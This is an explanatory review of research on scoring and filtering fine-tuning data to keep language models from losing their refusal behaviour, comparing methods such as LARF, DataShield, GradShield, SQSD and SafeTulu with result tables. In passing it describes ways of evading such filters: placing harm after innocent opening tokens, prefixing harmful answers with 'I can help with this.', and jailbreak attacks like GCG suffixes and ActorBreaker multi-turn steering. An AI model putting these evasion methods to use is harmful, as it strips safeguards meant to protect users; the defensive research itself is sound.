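Many of the highest-ranked samples involve lists. In Alpaca, 45 of the top 100 ask for one, such as a list of five activities to keep children occupied. About half of the top Dolly samples have answers that start in list format. When the ten harmful examples came from hate speech instead of illegal activities, 32 of the top 100 Alpaca samples were mathematics or unit conversions, including a request for the sum of 2 and 6. The choice of anchor affects which harmless samples look dangerous, so a developer with ten examples from one category may find only some of the problematic samples.

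He et al. then tested whether the format itself makes the model less safe. Training on 100 random list samples from Alpaca gave an ASR of 39.4%, and 100 random mathematics samples gave 56.3%, against 13.0% for random samples of all kinds. Rewriting the responses in random samples as lists, for instance by putting "1." in front, raised the ASR from 13.0% to 55.5%. The rewriting test is the most convincing because it keeps the subject of each sample and changes little except how the responses begin and look. Its result fits the idea that the model learns to open with something other than a refusal.

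### The gap between finding harmful samples and removing them

None of these experiments removed the highest-ranked samples from a large dataset and trained on the rest. Training on only the highest-ranked samples shows that they can cause harm, but training on the remaining data may also cause a lot of harm.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 samples each do 10 units of damage and the other 9,900 each do 0.5. A model trained only on the worst 100 would show twenty times as much damage as one trained on 100 of the others. But the worst 100 account for only 1,000 of the 5,950 total units, so removing them would prevent about 17% of the damage. The experiment by He and colleagues would produce much the same results whether the true figure was 17% or 90%. Adding up the damage from each sample is also only a rough approximation, because later samples may partly undo or repeat the effects of earlier ones.

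One pass over the whole Dolly dataset gave an ASR of 44.8%, not far below the 53.3% from five passes over the worst 100 samples, which is a reason for caution. If lists are the problem, Dolly contains many more than 100 of them, and the samples ranked just below the cut-off may do almost as much harm as those above it.

An experiment on GSM8K comes closest to testing a defence, but it kept the 100 lowest-ranked samples instead of removing the highest-ranked ones.

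| Training data | ASR | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0% | 18.4% |
| 100 random samples | 41.0% | 21.0% |
| 100 highest-ranked | 53.4% | 21.0% |
| 100 lowest-ranked | 19.4% | 19.2% |

He and colleagues describe the accuracies after training as similar, and given the variation between runs, they may well be. But training on random samples raised accuracy by 2.6 points over the original model, while training on the lowest-ranked samples raised it by 0.8. Choosing the safer samples may have lost most of a small benefit, but an experiment with 100 samples is too small to tell. They leave selecting larger datasets that are both useful and safe to later work.

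### Two scores based on activations

Two later papers did remove data, and both propose scores that use activations, the numbers each layer of the network passes to the next, instead of gradients. Activations take little compute because the model only has to read the sample. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues scored 10,000 Alpaca samples on one GPU in half an hour with their own method, DataShield, and in three and a half hours with the anchor score.

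LARF, the layer-aware filter by Li and colleagues, keeps the two-anchor idea but changes what it compares. It first looks for the layer that matters most for refusal. It makes the parameters of one layer 10% or 20% larger or smaller and counts how many of 110 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model refuses. The layer with the biggest change in refusals wins. LARF then reads each sample's activation at the end of the response, $r$, and computes

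$$\text{score} = \cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}}),$$

where the two reference vectors are averages over harmful requests with harmful responses and with refusals. The references span 20 listed categories of harm, with five examples from each.

DataShield instead looks for a direction in the activations that separates complying from refusing. It takes 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful response and a refusal, and subtracts the average activation for refusals from the average for harmful responses. Call the result, scaled to length one, $v$. It uses the layer in which the two groups are furthest apart along this direction relative to their spread. The score of a sample is

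$$\text{score} = (h_{\text{training}} - h_{\text{own}}) \cdot v,$$

where $h_{\text{training}}$ is the average activation over the training response and $h_{\text{own}}$ is the same for the response the model would have written itself. A sample scores high if its response is more compliant than the model's own would be.

Generating a response for every sample would take too long, so DataShield approximates $h_{\text{own}}$ with the activation at the end of the prompt. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues support this shortcut with correlations above 0.9 between the score and GPT-4's ratings of compliance. Those correlations are between dataset averages, so they don't show that the score ranks samples correctly within a dataset.

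### What happened when the filters removed data

Li and colleagues took 10,000 samples each of programming, medical and mathematical data and removed the 2,000 with the highest scores. They compared this with removing 2,000 at random. They tested the models on DirectHarm4, a benchmark of requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation that fine-tuned models especially often fail to refuse. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the table gives the share with the worst grade.

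| Model | Training data | Random removal | Anchor score | LARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Programming | 28.00% | 25.25% | 22.00% |
| Llama3-8B | Medical | 29.25% | 32.75% | 28.75% |
| Llama3-8B | Mathematics | 18.75% | 18.00% | 18.00% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Programming | 14.50% | 10.75% | 10.25% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Medical | 11.00% | 20.50% | 10.25% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Mathematics | 14.50% | 16.50% | 14.50% |
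| Qwen2.5-7B | Programming | 37.50% | 33.25% | 31.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Medical | 25.75% | 22.50% | 20.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 26.25% | 25.50% | 25.50% |

Across the nine cases, the ASR averaged 22.8% with both random removal and the anchor score, and 20.1% with LARF. The anchor score helped on programming data for all three models, but on medical data it left both Llama models with a higher ASR than random removal did. LARF was never worse than random removal, but the two were equal in one case, and LARF was better by less than one point in four others. On medical data with larger models, LARF lowered the ASR from 56.50% to 55.75% for Llama3-70B and from 26.25% to 20.25% for Qwen2.5-72B.

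Task performance hardly depended on which samples the filter removed. LARF's scores on the programming, medical and mathematical tests were all within 0.7 points of those for random removal. The anchor score lowered the programming result once and raised it once, by at most 1.8 points, which is only three of that test's 164 problems. There is no result for training on all 10,000 samples, so the experiment can't show how removing a fifth of the data affected task performance, or how much safer the models were than with no filter.

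Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran the test on general instruction data. They drew 10,000 samples each from Alpaca and Dolly. For each score, they removed the top-scoring 20% and trained on the rest. These are the results on DirectHarm4, this time with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Model | Training data | Before fine-tuning | No filter | Anchor score | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
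| Llama3-8B | Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 17.75% | 15.00% | 14.25% |
| Llama3-8B | Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 78.50% (doubtful) | 62.50% | 60.00% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 52.00% | 39.50% | 32.50% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 71.50% | 50.25% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 60.25% | 34.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% (doubtful) | 56.50% | 52.25% | 51.25% |

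The two doubtful figures probably come from a copying error. On all three benchmarks in the paper, the anchor results for Llama3 on Dolly are identical to the unfiltered results for Qwen2.5 on Dolly.

In the four unaffected rows, the anchor score lowered the ASR by 1.5 to 9.75 points, LARF by 8.75 to 30.25, and DataShield by 9.5 to 35. This is much better evidence that removal can help than anything in the original paper. But every model trained on filtered Dolly still answered close to half of the requests or more, and Li and colleagues say that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

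The test by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues has no random-removal control and reports no task results. The missing control matters less for comparing filters, since each removed the same number of samples, but they may have removed different amounts of text. Both activation scores tend to pick long responses. For example, the 1,000 Alpaca samples that LARF ranks as most harmful for Llama3 average 354 tokens, against 138 for the whole dataset. Removing 20% of the samples may therefore remove far more than 20% of the text, and part of the advantage over the anchor score could come from training on less text. A control that randomly removes samples with the same total number of tokens would show whether it does.

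### How far to trust the comparison

Both papers attribute the anchor score's weak results to the ten-token limit. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue that the harmful signal often comes later in a response. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker could write ten innocent tokens and put the harm after them, and that longer sequences make gradient similarity less effective. The limit is a weakness against an attacker but may matter less for ordinary data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that training on high-risk samples changed the model's responses to harmful requests most in the first few tokens. Neither paper reports the anchor score with gradients computed over more than ten tokens, which would test this explanation directly.

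These comparisons also come from researchers proposing competing methods, and the versions of the anchor score they tested differ slightly from the original. Li and colleagues gave it the same references as LARF, with 20 categories of harm. This treats the two methods equally, but He and colleagues had deliberately used a single category because they suspected that mixing several would add noise. Reddy and colleagues reran the anchor score as a 20% filter on a much larger dataset and also report that their own method beat it.

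The two papers also report very different results for the anchor score. After training Llama3-8B on the 1,000 Alpaca samples that the score ranks as safest, Li and colleagues report an ASR of 4.25% on DirectHarm4, while Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report 30%. For SEAL, another rival method, Li and colleagues report exactly the same ASR for the highest-ranked samples as for the lowest-ranked ones in all 18 comparisons, which is hardly possible if they trained on different data. The activation scores are probably better than the anchor score on these datasets, because the gaps are large and mostly consistent, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

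The LARF and DataShield papers did not test whether filtering makes models worse at writing the kinds of answers it removes most. Of the 1,000 Alpaca samples that LARF ranks as most harmful, 516 have point-by-point answers when the ranking is for Llama3 and 872 when it is for Llama3.1, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000. On Dolly, DataShield mostly flags brainstorming and open-ended questions, and it ranks classification and extraction tasks as safe. A few of the flagged samples are questionable, such as one that explains how to fake a fever to get out of school, but most are normal examples of what people want from an assistant.

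## GradShield and SQSD: estimating each sample's effect on safety

The anchor and activation scores rank samples, but the developer still has to guess how many to remove. GradShield, which Hu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, searches for the cut-off by retraining the model and testing its safety. SQSD (Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation), also from 2026, does not set a cut-off. Its developers tested it on ordinary instruction data, whereas the GradShield experiments all mix in data written to be harmful or to make the model obedient.

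### A measure of safety that has a gradient

Ideally, a developer would calculate how much each training sample raises the attack success rate, but that rate has no usable gradient because measuring it requires generating text and then judging it. GradShield instead uses a simpler score, the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure" as the first word of the model's response to a harmful request. A logit is the raw number the network gives a token before converting it into a probability. A score of 3 means "I" is about 20 times as likely as "Sure", while a score of −1 means it is about a third as likely.

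Hu and colleagues chose "I" and "Sure" after tracking three models during fine-tuning on harmful examples. At the start, "I" was the most likely first word on every test prompt for the two Llama models and on about 85% of prompts for Qwen2.5-7B. "Sure" replaced it within 10 to 15 training steps for Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, and within 20 to 25 for Llama-2. The score began to fall at about the same time as the attack success rate began to rise. The score would presumably need different words for a model that begins its refusals differently.

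An attacker could try to fool this score by writing harmful responses that begin with "I". Hu and colleagues tested this by putting "I can help with this." in front of every harmful response in the training data. GradShield reduced the share of harmful test requests that the fine-tuned model answered from 100% without a filter to 7%. The filter still worked because a sample's gradient depends on the whole response, including the instructions that follow the opening. A harder test would be to optimise the samples against the score itself.

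### From the safety score to a score for each sample

Let $S$ be the safety score and $u(z)$ the gradient of sample $z$ after the optimiser has rescaled it. GradShield computes

$$\text{score}(z) = \langle u(z), \nabla S \rangle,$$

which Hu and colleagues call the Finetuning Implicit Harmfulness Score. A positive score marks a sample that lowers safety.

To first order, this number approximates the difference in safety between training with the sample and training without it. If the sample is inserted at a random point in a training run that otherwise never sees it, the step on the sample changes safety directly, and the inner product estimates this change. Every later step then starts from slightly different parameters and so has a slightly different effect. The approximation ignores these later differences. Each is of order $\eta^2$, but there can be as many of them as there are steps.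 The proof assumes that the two runs stay close after the insertion. If training drove them apart, the later differences could outweigh the direct effect.

Hu and colleagues tested how much the choice of harmful request matters by scoring 500 training samples with each of ten requests. The scores from one request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from the other nine. However, the samples came from two harmless datasets and three harmful ones, so any request that separates the harmful datasets from the harmless ones would produce a high correlation, even if it ranked the harmless samples almost at random.

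Scoring needs one backward pass (the calculation that produces a gradient) per sample. In a test by Hu and colleagues, this took about as long as one epoch of training (a full pass through the data), so they estimate that scoring adds 25% to the computation for a typical four-epoch run. If the first model fails its safety test, the developer also has to train a second one on the filtered data, which brings the total to roughly nine epochs' worth of computation instead of four.

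### How GradShield decides how much to remove

GradShield filters the data only if a model fine-tuned on all of it fails a safety test. To choose a cut-off, it checks whether two bell curves fit the samples' scores much better than one. If they do, it assigns each sample to a curve and sets the cut-off at the highest score in the lower-scoring group. Otherwise, it sets the cut-off two standard deviations above the average score. It then fine-tunes the original model on the samples below the cut-off and repeats the safety test. It can then try other cut-offs, including higher ones that keep more of the data. Hu and colleagues report that the first cut-off was enough in almost all their experiments.

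The disadvantage of a fixed budget is that it can remove too many samples or too few. With the usual mixture of 1,000 task samples and 100 harmful ones, a filter that always removes 20% would discard 220 samples, at least 120 of them useful. On a clean set of 10,000 samples, it would discard 2,000 unnecessarily. If half of a set of 1,000 were harmful, it would leave at least 300 harmful samples in place.

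GradShield's search lets a developer decide how safe the final model has to be instead of guessing how much of the data is harmful. This seems better because the developer can measure the model's safety. But ordinary data that gradually weakens a model's refusals may not form a separate group of high scores. The fallback rule would then remove only about 2.3% of the samples if the scores followed a normal distribution, and the search would need further rounds of trial and error to find the right amount.

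### Results on mixtures with harmful data

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA. Hu and colleagues took 1,000 samples from SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries, and added 100 harmful samples from one of three sources. The first has harmful questions with direct answers. The second has conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming, in which people tried to provoke harmful responses. The third has examples that train the model to be an absolutely obedient agent. Qi and colleagues found that moderation tools could not flag this kind of data.

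Among the competing methods, OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard remove samples based on their content, and SEAL learns which samples to select. SafeInstr adds 100 safety examples to the training data. BackdoorAlign adds 11, each with a special prefix that the operator also uses after deployment. Safe LoRA changes the LoRA matrices after training. The attack success rate in the table is the share of 100 harmful questions that get a response without a standard refusal phrase.

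| Defence | Harmful questions and answers | Red-teaming conversations | Obedient-agent examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| No defence | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI moderation | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| SafeInstr | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| BackdoorAlign | 84% | 2% | 11% |
| Safe LoRA | 99% | 18% | 62% |
| SEAL | 98% | 15% | not reported |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

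GradShield is the only method in the table that did well in all three columns, though SafeInstr and BackdoorAlign both beat it on the red-teaming data. Hu and colleagues claim that GradShield keeps the rate consistently under 6%, which is slightly too strong, since the rate was exactly 6% on that data and higher in some later tests.

On openly harmful answers, Llama Guard did nearly as well without computing any gradients, so the evidence for GradShield comes mostly from the obedient-agent examples. Those runs used five passes and three times the learning rate of the other runs. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was therefore about 0.2, five times its value in the other runs. In theory, the estimate should be less accurate under these conditions, but the filter still worked in all five repetitions, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

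The comparison has no random-removal control, but this matters less here than it would for ordinary data, because removing a random 10% of the samples would leave about 90 of the 100 harmful ones, and the model would probably still be very unsafe. A more serious omission is the anchor score of He and colleagues, the closest earlier method.

Hu and colleagues got similar results on AG News, where the model classifies news articles, and on the two ARC sets of school science questions. For each dataset, they mixed 1,000 samples with 100 of the harmful questions and answers.

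| Task | Task accuracy before | No filter | GradShield | ASR, no filter | ASR, GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 75% | 92% | 91% | 99% | 5% |
| GSM8K | 86% | 83% | 87% | 97% | 0% |
| ARC, easy | 87% | 97% | 94% | 96% | 4% |
| ARC, challenge | 74% | 81% | 79% | 99% | 5% |

The lowest rate for any rival in these four experiments was 52%, but the experiments did not include Llama Guard, the strongest rival on this kind of harmful data. The filter also worked on Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, where it reduced rates from 96–99% to 1% or less.

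Hu and colleagues kept the total at 1,000 samples and varied the share that was harmful. The filter worked less well on its own when most of the samples were harmful.

| Harmful share | ASR, no filter | After one search | After two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | not needed |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | not needed |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

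When 90% of the samples were harmful, the first search achieved almost nothing, probably because it looked for unusually high scores and most of the scores came from harmful samples. This matters little for an honest developer, whose data would rarely contain so many harmful samples.

GradShield also depends on starting from a safe model. Hu and colleagues computed the scores with models already trained on some of the harmful data, used those scores to filter a data mixture, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on what was left. The final model became more harmful as the scoring model did. Scores from models trained only on harmless data still filtered well.

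### Whether the filter discards useful samples

Task accuracy after filtering was 1 to 3 points lower than without a filter on three of the four tasks in the table, and 4 points higher on GSM8K. Each test had only 100 cases, so these are differences of one to four questions and could easily be due to chance. On GSM8K, unfiltered fine-tuning had made the model slightly worse than the original, so there was no improvement for a filter to preserve.

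The results tables do not report how many task samples GradShield removed by mistake, and the number can't be inferred from the summary scores. Summary quality, measured by word overlap with a reference summary, rose from 0.34 before fine-tuning to between 0.51 and 0.54 under every defence. The unfiltered model scored 0.51 when trained on 100 summaries, in the test with 90% harmful data, and 0.52 when trained on 900. The model evidently learns most of this task from very few examples, so a filter could discard hundreds of good ones with hardly any effect on the score. A harder task, on which accuracy keeps improving with more data, would be a much better test.

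These experiments also provide little evidence about ordinary data that weakens safety. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data alone, the model's average harmfulness stayed close to 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, so the filter had no damage to prevent.

### The directions behind SQSD

SQSD, presented in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, addresses that case. It compares each sample's update with two directions in parameter space, both obtained by training the model. The danger direction is the change in the model's parameters after fine-tuning on 3,000 unsafe responses. There are two versions of it, one from the Aegis dataset and one from BeaverTails. The safety direction is the change after training on 10,000 pairs of responses with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other.

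They tested whether these directions affect safety by moving the parameters along them without further training. Moving in either danger direction made all three test models less safe. The safety direction made Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct safer, but it helped Llama-2-7B-Chat only over a short distance, probably because that model was already very safe.

During fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, the parameters drifted steadily in the danger directions and hardly moved along the safety direction in all six combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly samples, an automatic safety score fell only from 5 to 4 over the first and fastest part of the drift, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. If damage builds up like this, a filter might only need to remove enough harmful samples to keep the model out of the region where safety collapses. Llama-3.1 declined more evenly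 on Alpaca, so this pattern may not be general.

The drift suggests that the model moves towards danger, but some of this apparent movement could reflect what any supervised fine-tuning does to a model, such as teaching it to answer directly in a certain format. The drift and the danger directions both come from supervised fine-tuning, while the safety direction comes from DPO. Comparing the drift with a direction from supervised fine-tuning on safe responses would help to separate the general effects of fine-tuning from movement towards danger.

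### How SQSD scores a sample

For each parameter matrix $m$ that LoRA adjusts, SQSD calculates the update $\Delta W_m(z)$ that one training step on sample $z$ would cause. The score is

$$\text{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \Big[\cos\big(\Delta W_m(z), V_{\text{danger},m}\big) - \cos\big(\Delta W_m(z), V_{\text{safety},m}\big)\Big],$$

where $V_{\text{danger},m}$ and $V_{\text{safety},m}$ are the parts of the two directions that belong to that matrix. A high score marks a risky sample. The formula uses updates, which point against the gradient, so the signs are the reverse of those for a gradient.

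Ignoring the scaling of the cosines, this score approximately compares how much a sample's loss falls in two models, one trained on unsafe responses and one trained to be safer. To first order, the inner product of a sample's update with a direction is proportional to how much the sample's loss would fall if the model moved all the way along that direction. Suppose a sample has a loss of 2.0 in the original model, 1.6 in the model trained on unsafe responses and 1.9 in the one trained to be safer. The loss falls by 0.4 in the first and only 0.1 in the second, so the sample gets a positive score. The approximation is rough because it applies a formula for small steps to an entire training run.

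Using cosines is essential. Without scaling, the highest-ranked Dolly samples had responses averaging only 12 tokens, and the ranking mostly stopped working. The developers traced this to two places where the loss is high, the first token of a response and the point where a short response ends sooner than the model predicts. When a response has only a few tokens, these raise its average loss and produce a large gradient. This probably also explains why He and colleagues found that unscaled gradients favoured short samples. Short responses are not especially harmful in themselves, since fine-tuning on a group of Dolly samples averaging three tokens per response gave an attack success rate of only 1.82%.

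### Results on harmless data alone

SQSD's developers ranked each dataset's samples, divided them into five groups of 1,000 and trained a separate model on each group for ten passes. They did not set a cut-off. The table gives the attack success rates with the BeaverTails direction, on a set of harmful questions across many categories.

| Model and data | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
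|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.27% | 29.45% | 10.18% | 7.27% | 2.55% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.91% | 19.09% | 18.73% | 7.27% | 3.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 79.82% | 57.27% | 37.45% | 5.27% | 4.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.82% | 27.27% | 25.45% | 9.64% | 0.36% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 45.27% | 14.73% | 5.45% | 2.55% | 0.36% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 30.00% | 1.45% | 2.00% | 0.00% | 0.18% |

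This is some of the clearest evidence that harmless samples differ widely in their effect on safety. It also suggests that the right amount to remove depends on the model. For Llama-2 on Alpaca, nearly all the damage comes from the top group, while for Llama-3.1 on Dolly the second and third groups are still very harmful. But none of these models was trained on the four groups that would remain together after filtering out the top one, so the experiment has the same main weakness as the one by He and colleagues.

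Counting both danger directions, the rate fell steadily from the first group to the last in 10 of 12 cases. It did so in one of six cases with the anchor score and in none with LARF. LARF's top group for Qwen3 on Dolly was more harmful, at 84.18%, but its overall ranking was less reliable. The results also vary by test. On AdvBench, another set of requests, Qwen3 had a rate of 75.96% after training on the third Alpaca group, compared with 70.00% for the first. The third group gave much lower rates on the other two tests, so the AdvBench result may be an error or an oddity of one run.

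The most surprising alternative to SQSD is a reward model, which rates how safe a piece of text is without using the model to be fine-tuned. Ranking samples by these ratings gave an average gap of 43.8 percentage points between the first and last groups, compared with 49.9 for SQSD. When SQSD used only the Aegis direction, its average gap was 44.5 points, barely larger than the reward model's. Moderation tools may miss these samples largely because they only flag text above a fixed level of harm. A ranking can use small differences below that level, so developers could try the reward model first, since it takes less computation than SQSD.

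SQSD needs more preparation than GradShield, and some of it casts doubt on the results. The developers found that the score works best with gradients from a model whose safety is about to change sharply, so they used checkpoints from earlier fine-tuning runs. With a less sensitive starting point, the top Dolly group for Qwen3 gave a rate of 38.36% instead of 71.27%. They normally chose the most sensitive checkpoint, but sometimes used the third or fourth most sensitive when scores from the first did not consistently predict the damage. In those cases, they chose the checkpoint using the outcome they were trying to predict, which makes the ranking look more reliable than it would be on new data.

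A ranking from one model partly carries over to others. Scores from Qwen3-8B ordered the Dolly groups correctly for the 14B and 32B versions, so a developer could score data with a small model before training a large one. They also ordered the groups correctly for Llama-3.1-8B, but the lowest-risk group still gave a rate of 28%, compared with 4.73% when the scores came from Llama-3.1 itself, so scores from a different model seem better at finding dangerous samples than at confirming that samples are safe.

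Training settings can matter as much as the choice of samples. The rate for Qwen3's top Dolly group was only 13.9% when the developers lowered the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.00001. A model trained at a lower learning rate may also learn less of the task, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* measured only safety, so its experiments can't show how either the lower learning rate or the removal of risky samples would affect task performance. When Chen and colleagues later used SQSD as a baseline, it led on some safety tests but was less consistent on others.

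## SafeTulu: filtering a training set of 939,343 examples

LARF, DataShield and GradShield were tested by filtering sets of at most 10,000 samples, far fewer than a general-purpose assistant trains on. In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues presented SimpleLoRIF, a gradient score that needs little enough compute to use on about a million samples. They used it to score Tülu 3, a public training set of 939,343 examples, then removed the highest-scoring 20% and called the rest SafeTulu.

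### How SimpleLoRIF compresses a gradient

The scoring model, Qwen 3 0.6B, has about 600 million parameters, so storing its full gradient for every example in Tülu 3 would take more than a petabyte. SimpleLoRIF instead compresses the gradients using a scheme from LoRIF, a method that Li, Le and colleagues (2026) developed to trace a model's outputs back to its training data.

The scheme works on one parameter matrix at a time. For a single example, the gradient of such a matrix is a sum over the example's tokens,

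$$G = \sum_t \delta_t\, x_t^{\top},$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. SimpleLoRIF multiplies every $x_t$ and every $\delta_t$ by fixed random matrices that shrink them to 32 numbers each. The sum then gives a 32 by 32 matrix $M$, with 1,024 entries, and the full gradient never has to exist in memory. Random shrinking of this kind preserves inner products on average, though any single one comes out slightly wrong.

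The second step replaces $M$ with the closest matrix of the form $uv^{\top}$, where $u$ and $v$ have 32 entries each. That leaves 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. The inner product of two compressed gradients is

$$\langle uv^{\top}, u'v'^{\top} \rangle = (u \cdot u')(v \cdot v').$$

For example, let $u = (1, 2)$, $v = (3, 1)$, $u' = (2, 0)$ and $v' = (1, 1)$. Writing out both matrices, multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 8. The shortcut gives the same result, since $u \cdot u' = 2$, $v \cdot v' = 4$ and $2 \times 4 = 8$.

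Computing the gradients also takes a lot of compute. The backward pass normally takes about twice as long as reading the example, and it runs from the last layer towards the first. SimpleLoRIF stops it once it has covered the last four blocks (the repeated groups of layers that make up the network). Reddy and colleagues chose four after testing how well the scores identified mathematics problems that a model had newly learnt to solve from its training data. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a random newly solved problem scores higher than a random other one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and using six or eight added little.

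An AUC of 0.684 is modest, and a setting that works for mathematics may not be best for safety. LARF and DataShield both search for the layer that best separates refusing from complying, whereas SimpleLoRIF uses the last layers because they take little compute.

### Leaving out the curvature correction

LoRIF also corrects its scores for curvature, as influence functions do. Reddy and colleagues omit this correction because a filter only has to rank the samples, but the correction also changes the ranking. The LoRIF experiments on GPT2-small measured how well each method ranked models retrained on different parts of the data. The rank correlation was 0.312 for an earlier method with the correction and 0.058 for plain inner products. On OLMo-3-7B, the gap was smaller. One extra training step on each method's top-ranked examples raised the probability of the target response by 0.546% with the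 correction and 0.411% without it.

But those tests trace one output at a time, while a safety filter compares each sample with thousands of unsafe responses. Averaging over so many should cancel some of the noise, so the loss from dropping the correction may be smaller here. Nobody has compared SafeTulu with a version that keeps the correction. Scores for single examples are noisy in any case. When LoRIF retrained GPT2-small without each of 50 examples in turn, the full method's scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.40 with the measured effects.

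### Scoring against clusters of unsafe responses

The reference set consists of 43,469 unsafe responses with their prompts from SafeRLHF, a public collection of answers that people have labelled for safety, so a high score marks a sample to remove. Instead of averaging all the responses into one reference, Reddy and colleagues group them into clusters by gradient. The score of sample $x$ against cluster $c$ is its average inner product with the cluster's members,

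$$\text{score}(x, c) = \frac{1}{|c|} \sum_{t \in c} \sum_{\ell} (u_\ell^x \cdot u_\ell^t)(v_\ell^x \cdot v_\ell^t),$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers. Each sample belongs to the cluster with which it scores highest.

This partly solves the problem that an average can hide opposite effects on different kinds of harm, because a sample still gets a high score for the kind it makes worse.

Embedding all of Tülu 3 took 61 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre processors. The models later trained on the filtered data were all different from the scoring model, so the first-order formula for the change in safety loss does not apply to them directly. The filter works only if one model's ranking carries over to others, as SQSD's rankings partly did.

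### The training sets and the attacks

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) built the dataset, described in *Tülu 3*, to turn a pre-trained model into an assistant and teach it skills including safety, mathematics and coding. Their finished 8B model, which also went through two later stages of training, averaged 85.5 on their safety tests, compared with 75.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The Tülu 3 data therefore differs from Alpaca and Dolly, which contain little safety data. Reddy and colleagues don't report an attack success rate (ASR) from before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results whether the full dataset made their models less safe. The filter may have prevented damage to safety or made the safety training more effective.

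They trained Qwen 3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Olmo 2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on five versions of the data:

- all of Tülu 3
- Tülu 3 without a random 20%
- Tülu 3 without the 20% that a language model judged least safe
- Tülu 3 without the 20% that ranked highest on the anchor score of He and colleagues
- SafeTulu

Each combination had three runs with different random seeds. The paper lists a single training length, 2,297 steps of 128 sequences. If this length applied to every version, the models trained on filtered data had as many updates as the others, so their lower ASRs cannot be due to fewer updates.

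Both safety tests use harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, and a classifier grades the responses. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) appends a string of tokens to each request. The string starts as 20 exclamation marks, and the attack changes them over 500 steps to make the model more likely to begin with a compliant phrase. The attacker needs access to the model's parameters. ActorBreaker, the conversational attack, asks innocent questions about people, organisations and documents connected with the harmful goal, and steers towards that goal over several turns. It counts as successful if any response along any conversation path is unsafe. There is no test with plain harmful requests, which most of the other papers use.

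### Results on safety

The table gives the ASR in percent, with the standard error over the three runs.

| Model and attack | Full data | Random removal | Judge | Anchor score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B, GCG | 47.7 ± 0.7 | 52.0 ± 2.1 | 47.3 ± 1.2 | 46.3 ± 2.6 | 37.0 ± 1.5 |
| Llama 1B, GCG | 38.0 ± 1.5 | 40.0 ± 0.6 | 39.0 ± 1.6 | 35.3 ± 2.0 | 30.3 ± 0.3 |
| Olmo 1B, GCG | 48.3 ± 0.3 | 48.0 ± 1.0 | 46.3 ± 2.3 | 49.0 ± 1.2 | 41.3 ± 2.4 |
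| Llama 8B, GCG | 11.7 ± 0.3 | 9.7 ± 0.7 | 8.7 ± 0.7 | 9.3 ± 0.7 | 7.0 ± 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.7B, ActorBreaker | 43.0 ± 4.4 | 41.7 ± 2.7 | 39.7 ± 0.9 | 42.0 ± 2.6 | 36.3 ± 1.2 |
| Llama 1B, ActorBreaker | 42.7 ± 0.7 | 43.3 ± 2.0 | 41.7 ± 0.3 | 43.3 ± 1.5 | 39.7 ± 0.3 |
| Olmo 1B, ActorBreaker | 47.0 ± 1.2 | 46.0 ± 0.6 | 45.7 ± 0.3 | 46.7 ± 0.7 | 43.3 ± 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, ActorBreaker | 41.7 ± 1.5 | 43.7 ± 1.2 | 43.3 ± 1.5 | 41.3 ± 0.9 | 37.7 ± 2.3 |

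SafeTulu gave the lowest rate in every row. If the five training sets were equally good, a set chosen in advance would have the lowest GCG rate for all four models about once in 625 times, so the effect is very probably real. The ranking also seems to carry over to Llama and Olmo, even though the scores came from a small Qwen model.

Reddy and colleagues report a relative reduction in ASR of up to 22%, which refers to Qwen's fall from 47.7% to 37.0%, or 10.7 percentage points. The relative reduction was 20% for Llama 1B, 14% for Olmo and 40% for Llama 8B. Llama 8B's 40% amounts to only 4.7 points, and random removal alone accounts for 2.0 of them.

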